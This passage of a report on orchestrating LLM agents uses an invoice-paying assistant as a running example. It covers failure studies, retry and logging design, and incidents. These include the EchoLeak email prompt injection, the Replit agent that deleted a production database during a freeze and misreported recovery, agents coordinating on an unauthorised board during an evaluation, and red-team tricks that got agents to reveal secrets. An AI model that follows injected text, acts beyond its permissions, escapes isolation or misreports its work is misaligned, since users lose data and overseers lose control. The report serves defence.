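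| New arrangement | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 88.8% |

The largest gain, from 25.0% to 40.6%, is five more tasks out of 32, which could be due to chance. Even the best version of ChatDev failed most of the 32 programming tasks. The AG2 results are more reliable because they come from six repetitions on 200 problems. Better instructions helped both models, while the new arrangement helped GPT-4o but made no reliable difference to GPT-4.

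Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject in December with researchers from IBM. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* reports that they labelled 310 runs in which agents investigated faults in IT systems. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 types of failure, usually around a single bottleneck, while runs with GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3 because an early mistake stayed in the context and led to others.

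Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure in these runs, because agents declared faults fixed when they weren't. In the original study, incorrect verification was almost as common in ChatDev's successful runs (20%) as in its failed ones (25%), although that comparison seems to cover only 30 runs. The type of task may explain the difference, since a program can work despite a careless review, but an outage continues if the agent wrongly declares it fixed.

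### One agent or several?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, provide the comparison with single agents. The revised version of their paper covers nine models, six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Besides a single agent, it tests four arrangements:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and the program joins their answers without comparing them.
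- Centralised: an orchestrator gives work to three sub-agents and checks their results, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the sub-agents, which can also exchange some messages with one another.

The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change under each arrangement. A dash means the paper's main discussion gives no exact figure.

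| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – |
| Office tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | – | – |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

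Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The centralised system assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though neither task needed a separate agent, and it spent much of its budget on messages.

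In the accounts office, fifty unrelated invoices could go to several agents at once, but the steps for one invoice depend on each other and should probably stay with one agent.

All the arrangements had the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised system 27.7 and a hybrid one 44.3. That left about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the centralised system. The equal budget makes the comparison fair on cost, but a company willing to spend more might get better results from several agents than the table shows.

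Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Their table contains exceptions above and below that level. Decentralised agents helped with office tools, where a single agent scored 62.9%, and a centralised system did worse than a single agent at command-line work, where the single agent scored 34.4%.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper implies. The effect of the single-agent score passes the paper's strictest test, but it mostly shows that tasks one agent does well are easier for a team too. The interaction between that score and the number of agents, which would show that the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the score rises, does not pass. The 45% threshold is a reasonable prompt to test a single agent first, but it doesn't justify skipping that test.

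### How errors grew

The most quoted numbers from the study are its error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. Kim and colleagues estimated the factors from the tokens in each run's record and describe them as a measure of extra work caused by coordination failures. The factors do not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent failed on 53% of tasks.

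The share of tasks that failed tells a calmer story:

```
amplification = failure rate of the team / failure rate of one agent

independent     63.0% / 53.4%  =  1.18
hybrid          54.8% / 53.4%  =  1.03
centralised     53.7% / 53.4%  =  1.01
decentralised   52.3% / 53.4%  =  0.98
```

These ratios use the paper's average success rates. The paper reports a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure, which those averages don't fully support.

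*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) tries to explain the larger factors with a formal model. If n agents each handle one part of a task and make independent errors, the chance that at least one part fails is at most n times a single agent's failure rate. An orchestrator that detects some of the errors lowers this chance. The paper notes that Kim's factor for independent systems is 3.9 times the one for centralised systems, which in such a model would mean the orchestrator caught about three-quarters of the errors. But Kim's independent systems had three agents, so their factor in this model could be at most 3, and Kim's figure of 17.2 must measure something else.

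Central checking reduced contradictions and omissions. Agents working alone left out needed context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid systems, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones. But averaged over all six benchmarks, the centralised systems completed no more tasks than a single agent, so the effort of coordinating seems to have cancelled out the benefit of the checks.

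### Tests with newer models

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, announced that the study's formula picks the best arrangement for 87% of unseen tasks. Those came from the same benchmarks as the data behind the formula. The revised paper also tried the formula on three models from late 2025, using the web-research benchmark:

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
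|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The formula predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models, but they were best for none. The general pattern, that stronger models gain less from teams, held up better. GPT-5.2, the strongest model on its own, gained only three points from its best team, which is within the noise for a benchmark of 100 tasks. The Gemini models gained 14 points each.

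Other groups have since measured directly how much coordination reduces performance. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides a problem's information among several agents and compares their success with that of one agent that has all of it. Teams of two performed 15% to 49% worse than the single agent, and teams of 50 performed 80% to 100% worse on the harder tasks. This is a severe test, because a real designer would rarely split up information that fits in one model's context. The results are more relevant to organisations whose departments can't share their records.

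*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) paired 11 models on tasks that each could solve alone and also found that they performed worse together. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), increasing a group from 10 agents to 20 let most models complete more tasks in total, but cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency from 99.8% to 73.2% and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%.

Small gains from coordination may be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested whether two ways of sharing information between agents improved customer-service work, and found no detectable effect. In the first trial, one of the designs sent the model requests equivalent to those sent without coordination, so any difference between the two in that trial came from chance. A company could run the same design twice to see how much the scores differ before it credits a new design with an improvement.

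These studies suggest that adding a second agent requires a specific reason, such as work that can run in parallel or access to a separate source of evidence. None of them shows that using several agents is a bad idea in general.

### Saving a run and resuming it

Even a run without reasoning errors can stop partway if a server restarts or a service goes down. The usual remedy, as Schneider (2026), in *From Workflow Orchestration to Agentic Orchestration*, describes it, is to save the run's state and replay its events so that it can resume from a known point. One way to do this is:

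1. Before each step, the orchestrator records what it is about to do.
2. When the step ends, it records the result.
3. After a crash, it reads the record and finds the last completed step.
4. It takes the results of completed steps from the record instead of running them again.
5. It finds out what happened to any step that has a start but no result, then continues.

For agents, the record has to include the model's replies as well as the tools' results. If the orchestrator called the model again during recovery, the model might choose a different tool, and the rest of the record would no longer match the run.

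A saved result can also go out of date. If a colleague cancels order 2210 while the system is down, the resumed run still has the old order in its record. The program should fetch the order again just before it prepares the payment.

Step 5 is the hardest, because the record can't show whether an unfinished step took effect.

### How a retry pays an invoice twice

Suppose the clerk has released the £4,800 payment for order 2210, and the accounts program sends it to the bank:

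1. The program asks the bank to pay £4,800.
2. The bank pays the supplier.
3. The connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives.
4. The program treats the attempt as a failure and sends the request again.
5. The bank pays another £4,800.

Both programs followed their rules. The bank received two valid requests, and the accounts program can't distinguish a lost request from a lost reply.

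A unique request key solves this. The program attaches the same key to every attempt at the same payment, and the bank remembers which keys it has already handled:

```
# Accounts program: create and save the key before the first attempt
key = "order-2210/delivery-1"
repeat up to 3 times:
    reply = bank.pay(account, 4800, key)
    if reply == "paid": stop

# Bank
if key is new:   record the key and make the payment, as one operation
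else:            return the result of the first request
```

Now the second request returns "paid" and moves no money. An action is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once.

If the program created a new key for each attempt, the bank would treat a retry as a separate payment. If the bank recorded the key and made the payment as separate operations, a crash between them could lose the payment or repeat it. The bank should also refuse a request that reuses a key with a different amount or account.

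The model shouldn't write the key, because it might write "INV-7731" on one attempt and "invoice 7731" on the next, which would count as two payments. The invoice number is also a poor basis for the key, because the supplier chooses it and could send the same bill under a new number. A key based on the company's own order and delivery records also prevents paying that bill twice.

Other tools need different treatment:

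| Step | Effect of running it twice | Safe way to retry |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an order | None | Repeat it |
| Set an invoice's status to "paid" | None | Repeat it |
| Email a supplier | The supplier gets two emails | Use a key, or look in the sent folder first |
| Pay a supplier | The supplier gets two payments | Use a key, or ask the bank about the first attempt |

Asking the bank whether the first payment arrived is less reliable than using a key, because that payment may still be on its way when the bank answers. If the answer is unclear, the program should leave the payment to a person.

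### Which failures deserve a retry

A timeout or an overloaded service may clear up within seconds, so the orchestrator can retry, waiting longer before each attempt. Retrying won't help if a bank account is closed. A refusal by the clerk or a policy check is a decision, and the orchestrator shouldn't treat it as a fault to get around.

Retries at different layers multiply. If the model tries a tool three times, the orchestrator tries each of those calls three times, and the tool's code does the same, one request can become 27. One layer should therefore control the retries, and a layer of ordinary code is the easiest to limit.

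Retry rules don't help when a failure goes unnoticed. Live in the Future reports on a University of Illinois test that simulates a shop with 1,665 tools, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 11.4% when tools failed silently during the run. In the accounts office, a mailbox search that fails and returns an empty list looks the same as a week without invoices. The mailbox tool should report "search failed" and "nothing found" as separate results, and the orchestrator can raise an alarm if a normally busy week produces nothing.

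### Knowing when to stop

Three failure types in Cemri's first study concern stopping: repeated steps, unrecognised completion and early endings. Together they make up 34% of all the failures found. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in deployed systems that includes runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries.

Whether a run stops at the right time can depend more on the system's design than on the model. With the same Qwen model on the same 100 programming tasks, ChatDev failed to detect that it had finished in 94 runs, and MetaGPT failed to do so in three. But MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with one for ChatDev. Making a system stop more readily can therefore reduce missed endings but cause more early stops.

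Hard limits contain the damage when an agent doesn't stop on its own. A system needs limits on steps, time and money, because a step limit won't stop a single call that hangs for an hour, and a time limit won't stop a thousand expensive calls made within a few minutes. Sub-agents should share one spending limit. If each agent instead has its own £5 limit and can start three others, three levels of delegation can produce 40 agents, which could spend £200 in total.

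Loop detection can stop a run sooner. The simplest version looks for repeated tool calls with the same values and result. It misses an agent that rewords its search each time, and it can wrongly stop one that keeps checking whether a bank has confirmed a payment. Measuring progress works better. If the number of invoices with an outcome hasn't changed in ten steps, the orchestrator can pause the run and show a clerk where it got stuck.

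When a run reaches a limit, the system should report it as incomplete, settle any payment in progress, and list the invoices that remain.

For normal endings, Cemri and colleagues recommend putting the exit conditions in code and requiring evidence from outside the model, such as an alert that has actually cleared. The accounts office could use this test:

```
invoices = every invoice received this week       # from the mailbox
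finished = each invoice has exactly one outcome:
             a payment draft in the payment software,
             a query in the sent folder, or
             an entry in the clerk's task list
```

The list of invoices must come from the mailbox. If the agent supplied the list, any invoice it overlooked would be missing from both the work and the test.

Such a test can still be too easy to pass. One of ChatDev's chess programs passed review because the code compiled, although nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. An assistant that sent every invoice to the clerk would pass the accounts test without saving any work, so the office should also track how many invoices the assistant sends to the clerk.

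### Where reliability and security meet

Many of these measures also protect against attackers. A step limit that stops a confused agent also shortens a hijacked run. Checking quantities against the company's delivery record catches both misread quantities and false ones from a supplier. The record that lets a run resume also helps an investigator trace a payment back to the email that prompted it. Schneider recommends that this record include which agent performed each action and with what permissions.

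Recovery can undo some of this protection if the saved record is incomplete. If the record contains the text of an invoice but not its label as untrusted content, the resumed run may treat the text as the company's own. The record also needs to include the clerk's refusals so that they still apply after a restart. If the model had already read hostile text when the orchestrator saved the state, restoring that state also restores the text.

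Retries also help an attacker, because each one gives hidden text another chance to succeed.

The sharpest conflict concerns error messages. Finding another route after an error rescues honest runs, but false error reports exploit the same behaviour.

The orchestrator can ease the conflict by separating errors that its own code detects from errors that appear in text. If the code detects a connection timeout, the orchestrator can retry the same call with the same key. A sentence in a document claiming that the connection failed is untrusted content and shouldn't trigger a retry or give the agent another tool.

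Some useful errors fall between the two. For example, the bank's software might report that the file format has changed and name the new one. The model needs to read that message to find a fix, but an attacker who can write to the same log could plant a false one. In these cases, the agent can investigate with read-only tools and propose a repair for an engineer to approve. This slows recovery, and if the connection fails at night, the invoices may have to wait until morning.

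## What failures in deployed agents show

Failures in deployed agents expose parts of a system that laboratory studies usually leave out, such as the server that runs the orchestrator and the passwords on it. This section examines each case for four kinds of failure in the orchestration layer: in how it chose the next step, what a step could see, what authority a step had, and when the run stopped. Several of the most serious flaws fit none of these categories.

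### The orchestrator as ordinary software

The accounts assistant's orchestrator needs logins for the mailbox, the company's records and the payment software, plus a key for the service that runs the model. Anyone who controls the server can use them all without knowing anything about language models.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, examines attacks of this kind. Attackers exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to different models, and also collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

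The CVE list, the public catalogue of known software weaknesses, includes serious flaws in three products that people use to build agents and automated workflows. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited.

| | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | n8n, CVE-2026-21858 |
|---|---|---|---|
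| Kind of flaw | No login check on a function that can run code | User data accepted as one of the program's own objects | Poor checking of requests to a web form |
| What it exposed | The whole server | Secrets such as keys | Files on the server |
| Severity out of 10 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Fixed in version | 1.3.0 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 | 1.121.0 |
| Exploitation | Confirmed by CISA in May 2025 | Only a proof of concept in December 2025 | Attempts since January 2026, but not in CISA's catalogue by July |

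### Langflow

Langflow is a tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. One of its web endpoints accepts code to check it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), anyone could use that endpoint to run any code on the server without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue four weeks after the record appeared.

CIRCL's *CVE-2025-3248 (GCVE-0-2025-3248)* (2025), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, now also links the flaw to ransomware campaigns. Decoy servers received 2,253 connections aimed at it on one day in July 2026, more than a year after the fix, so attackers were still looking for unpatched servers, though the count doesn't show how many they found.

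Attackers have since exploited at least three more Langflow flaws. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attacks on one, CVE-2026-33017, began within 20 hours of its disclosure. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks on another in September. Both flaws let attackers run code without logging in.

The fourth flaw is a failure to check authority. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) explains that a logged-in user could run another user's workflow by supplying its ID. Langflow checked that the person had an account but not that they owned the workflow. It then ran the workflow with the victim's credentials, which made Langflow a confused deputy. The security company Sysdig watched one attacker instruct hijacked workflows to reveal the keys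 inside them.

On a company's own server, this flaw gave that attacker nothing beyond what CVE-2026-33017 already provided. It matters more on a shared service, where each customer's code runs in its own sandbox. There, an attacker confined to one sandbox can get into another customer's by asking the platform to run that customer's workflow.

Langflow has over 145,000 stars on GitHub, and popular software attracts more attackers and more researchers, so these four flaws don't show that it is less safe than its competitors. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* says OWASP found a similar pattern across 53 agent projects, where the number of security advisories seemed to rise with adoption and community activity as well as autonomy.

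### LangChain

LangChain, a library for building agents, can save an object as text and rebuild it later. It uses a marker to distinguish its own objects from ordinary data. MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) reports that when a user's data contained the same marker, LangChain saved the data unchanged and, on loading it, rebuilt it as one of its own objects.

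This resembles prompt injection, but programmers can reliably fix it by altering the marker wherever it appears in user data, so the loading code no longer recognises it.

Sources disagree about how much damage the flaw could do. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* says it could let an attacker run arbitrary code. In the official score, its impact is high on confidentiality but low on integrity, which fits the theft of secrets better than control of a server. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* shows that analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entered the same score in January 2026. CISA noted the day after publication that only a proof of concept existed, but that is little evidence of what attackers did later.

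### n8n

n8n is a platform for automating workflows, with or without a model in them. n8n (2026) says the flaw affected workflows that started with a web form and ended by returning a file. Someone who could reach the form might be able to read other files on the server, even without an account. Depending on the set-up, those files could help the attacker go further.

The company released the fix on 18 November 2025 but didn't announce the flaw until January, to give customers time to update before attackers learned of it. But this meant that customers who ran their own servers had no particular reason to hurry. After the announcement, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* warned that a working exploit was reportedly public, and suggested that anyone unable to update restrict access to public forms or take the server offline.

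The evidence of successful attacks is less clear than in Langflow's case. As of 8 January 2026, CISA had recorded no exploitation. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)* (2026) lists attempts against decoy servers from 27 January and a public report of successful exploitation in February, but the flaw was still missing from CISA's catalogue in July.

In *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*, Baines argues that this n8n flaw belongs in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. His company, VulnCheck, saw attacks on its own decoys, which is good evidence that people were using the flaw. He also points to a second n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, which lets a logged-in user run code and which CISA added to the catalog in March 2026. Together, the two flaws let an attacker run code without logging in, and VulnCheck found more than 14,000 exposed n8n servers still vulnerable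 to the second. The claim that attackers combine them is partly an inference from how well the flaws fit together.

An office that upgraded to version 1.121.0 would have fixed the file-reading flaw but not the second one, since NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* lists that version as still vulnerable to it. Only 1.121.1 and later releases in that line fix both, and Baines notes that researchers then found ways around the second fix as well.

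### Why a perfect plan doesn't help

Suppose the accounts office uses CaMeL and its planner writes a flawless program for order 2210. The interpreter, the policies and the data tags all run on the office's server. An attacker who can run code there may be able to switch off the policies, or take the payment credential and ignore the program altogether:

```
the plan's route:      planner → interpreter → policy check → payment software
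the attacker's route:  server → stolen credential → payment software
```

A plan controls only the requests that pass through the interpreter. The payment software sees a valid login in both cases.

An attack can even begin before the agent makes a plan. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of Microsoft's agent framework on PyPI, the public store of Python packages, contained code that stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for services that build software. The code ran whenever Python started, so an office that installed either release could have lost its credentials before its agent read any email.

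If an attacker compromises the orchestrator, only the protections outside it still work. A clerk still has to release each payment, and the payment software still enforces the limits on a narrow credential. But a separate service has to issue such credentials, because if the orchestrator holds the master credential that creates them, the attacker will steal that instead.

### EchoLeak and what one answer could see

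EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, a report on a 2025 conference talk, calls it a critical "zero-click" vulnerability through which a simple email could leak sensitive company data. Zero-click means the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment.

Aim Security found the flaw in Copilot and published its account in June 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with private company material and puts both in the model's context. The instructions lead the model to write private information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then requests the image automatically, which sends the information outside the company.

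The failure was in controlling what a step could see. An outsider's text and the company's private data reached the same model call, and nothing limited what the answer could contain. Copilot retrieved material and answered a question, as it was supposed to, so checking its steps against a transition graph would not have revealed a problem. A confidentiality label might have stopped the leak, but only if the system treated the image request as a message to whoever ran the image's server.

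Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack was possible against a widely used product, but it isn't evidence that criminals used it. The published account shows how the attack could be done and doesn't measure how often it would have worked.

Removing outside email from the assistant's input would have solved the problem, but it would also have made the product much less useful, because people want an assistant that can read their email. A narrower fix is to prevent answers from loading external content, or to keep private documents out of any step whose input includes a stranger's text.

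### Replit and a limit that was only text

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live production database, which held real records.

No attacker was involved. The model selected a bad next step, but the more basic failure was that the agent had permission to delete everything in the live database. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the model's context. If the freeze had also switched the agent's database login to read-only, the database would have rejected the command regardless of the model's output.

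Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. The separation changes what the agent can reach, so it doesn't require the model to follow instructions better. The company also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code.

The public account comes mainly from one user's posts about one project. It can't show how often coding agents ignore a freeze, since even a model that obeys such instructions 999 times in 1,000 could cause an incident like this one. It also doesn't show why the model issued the command. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model can write a plausible explanation of its action whether or not the explanation is correct.

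The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he later found that he could. Someone who relied on the agent's advice about recovery might have given up on data that still existed.

### The Hugging Face breach and an unplanned channel

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

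For orchestration, the important failure was in what each agent could read. Agents can communicate through any place where one can write and another can read, even if the designer tried to isolate them by giving each its own task and no tool for contacting the others. If all 1,200 agents can reach one such place, it connects 719,400 pairs of agents.

Agents in an ordinary office can also pass information through shared records. The accounts assistant's mail reader might have no way to contact the payments agent directly, but it might be able to write a note in a supplier's record that the payments agent reads the next day. A diagram of permitted handovers wouldn't include this route. To find it, the designer would have to list every file, record and mailbox that each agent can write to, then check which other agents read them.

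The breach doesn't show that ordinary business agents will start to coordinate on their own, because these agents were working on a hacking task in very large numbers. The attack might have succeeded even without the board.

### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

Incidents become public when someone notices and discloses them. Tests by a red team, a company's own group of attackers, give a different sample. NVIDIA's red team spent six months testing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. The agents it managed to exploit typically had the same four weaknesses.

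| Weakness | What it allows | NVIDIA's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who can use the agent | Anyone on the internal network can use an agent that holds another person's credentials | Answer only authorised users, with no more rights than the person asking |
| Tools that can run any code | An attacker who influences the model can run commands on the machine | Avoid command-line tools, or isolate them and list the permitted commands |
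| No limits on outgoing connections | Data can leave, and an attacker can connect directly to the machine | Block every connection that the task doesn't need |
| Secrets in plain text | The agent can find keys and tokens in files, settings and command histories | Keep secrets in a separate manager and issue short-lived, narrow tokens |

Removing the command-line tool didn't always prevent code from running, because an agent that can write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later executes. NVIDIA therefore advises limiting agents to a folder from which nothing can run.

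Blocking outgoing connections didn't fully protect the secrets either. The testers couldn't send them out over the network, so they gradually led the agent to display them in the chat. This was partly an orchestration failure, because the secrets didn't need to be in the model's context. A tool can use a key for the model without putting the key there.

Most of the four weaknesses on NVIDIA's list concern access, isolation and secrets, which security teams dealt with long before there were agents. None concerns the order of steps, false reports between agents or a tainted plan, so the list looks quite different from the laboratory findings.

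The two sets of findings are more compatible than this suggests. Triedman and colleagues assumed a code-running tool was present and studied how an attacker could reach it. NVIDIA's testers often reached it just by asking, for instance by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the agent.

The testers' methods also affect what they find. Someone who discovers a password in a settings file has little reason to spend a week forging status reports, so the agents may also be vulnerable to subtle attacks, which the list doesn't include. NVIDIA's examples mostly involve agents that people talk to through chat, and an agent that reads strangers' email and has no chat window for outsiders might have different problems. The post also omits how many agents the team tested and how many had each weakness.

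### Which to pay for first

A company with a limited budget has to decide whether to start with containment (the access rules, isolation and network limits around the agent) or with the design of the orchestration itself. NVIDIA clearly favours containment, since it recommends access control and other fixed rules outside the model as the first line of defence.

Containment is useful because a company doesn't have to foresee which failure will happen. A read-only login would have protected Lemkin's database from a confused model, a hijacked one or a thief with a stolen password. Containment also helps protect against flaws such as Langflow's, which no improvement to a plan can fix.

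Researchers who study control-flow design don't usually discuss budgets, but their results support a different order for some agents. Containment removes access that an agent doesn't need, so it is much less useful when the harm comes from access the agent must have. Copilot, for example, had to read both email and private documents to do its job, and the accounts assistant has to prepare payments.

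The accounts office could go through the harms it fears and ask whether the assistant could cause each one with only the access its job requires:

| Harm | Possible with only the necessary access? | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger runs code on the server | No | Updates, logins and network limits |
| The assistant deletes supplier records | No | A read-only login for those records |
| The assistant pays an account outside the register | No | A limit in the payment software |
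| A supplier receives another supplier's prices by email | Yes | Control over what the email-writing step can see |
| The assistant drafts a payment for chairs that haven't arrived | Yes | A required check against the delivery record |

The first three rows, which include the most destructive outcomes, support NVIDIA's order. The last two show why an office needs to go further, since every action in them is within the assistant's permissions.

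It makes sense for most companies to start with containment, because one measure often covers several kinds of failure and a missing login requirement can defeat every other protection. But if an agent reads text from outsiders and can also make payments or send private data, the company should settle the orchestration before deploying it. Adding orchestration later can mean rebuilding the agent or, as with CaMeL, documenting every tool's output first.

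Some measures involve both security and development work, and which budget covers them is mostly an accounting question. For example, a credential that expires after one payment draft limits what a thief can do with it, but someone also has to design the handover that requests it.

### What a run's record has to contain

Suppose the clerk finds a draft payment that nobody can explain. An ordinary log might show only that the assistant's account created it at 10:32.

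In the talk that Infosecurity Magazine covered, Sean Morgan of the security company Protect AI said that investigators need to follow an orchestrator step by step and see when it took on a role or gained extra permissions.

VPN Central reports that OWASP recommends logging tool calls, agents' decisions and the path of each delegation. For the payment draft, a record that lets someone reconstruct the decision could look like this:

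```
run 412, step 7, requested by the coordinator at step 5
  seen:       clerk's request (trusted)
              order 2210 (trusted)
              numbers from the invoice (untrusted, from email 9031)
  versions:   model, instructions, tool descriptions, framework, policies
  proposed:   prepare_payment(account on record, £4,800)
  check:      "registered accounts only" → allowed
  authority:  one draft up to £4,800, granted by the clerk at 10:30,
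              expires at 10:40
  result:     draft 88 created
```

The "seen" entry has to show what the model received at that step, since the orchestrator may have shortened or left out earlier text. Storing the whole context at every step quickly becomes wasteful. The system can instead store each item once and list which items each step received. In a 20-step run where each step adds one item, this means storing 20 items instead of 210.

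Versions matter because the same request can lead to a different action after an update. An office could also use them to check whether a run had used one of the poisoned releases of Microsoft's framework. The record should keep the proposed call separate from the result, because a refused payment can be the first sign of an attack. If a person approved the step, the record should include exactly what that person saw on screen.

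Even a complete record can't show which sentence in the context led the model to its choice. Investigators can test a suspicion by rerunning the step in isolation, with recorded results in place of real tool calls. If the model proposes the strange payment in nine of ten runs with the email present and in none without it, the email was very probably the cause. This test requires the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. The agent's own explanation of why it acted is much weaker evidence, as Lemkin's experience with the restored database suggests.

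The record should never contain the credentials themselves, because a log with working keys in it would recreate the fourth weakness on NVIDIA's list. An identifier for each credential is enough to establish which one the agent used and who granted it.

If the record is stored on the orchestrator's server, an attacker who exploits a flaw like Langflow's can delete or rewrite it. The orchestrator should send each entry to a separate system that lets it add entries but not change or delete them. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator could still send false entries, but the earlier ones would remain intact.

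The orchestrator's log also covers only what passes through the orchestrator. Someone who reads a file through a faulty n8n form may leave traces only in the web server's log, and someone who makes a payment directly with a stolen credential may leave them only in the payment software's log. Messages on an unauthorised board would appear in network and file logs. The office therefore needs to keep those logs too, synchronise their clocks and, where possible, attach the run number to each request. If a payment appears in the payment software's log with no matching step in any run, investigators should look for a stolen credential before they examine the model.
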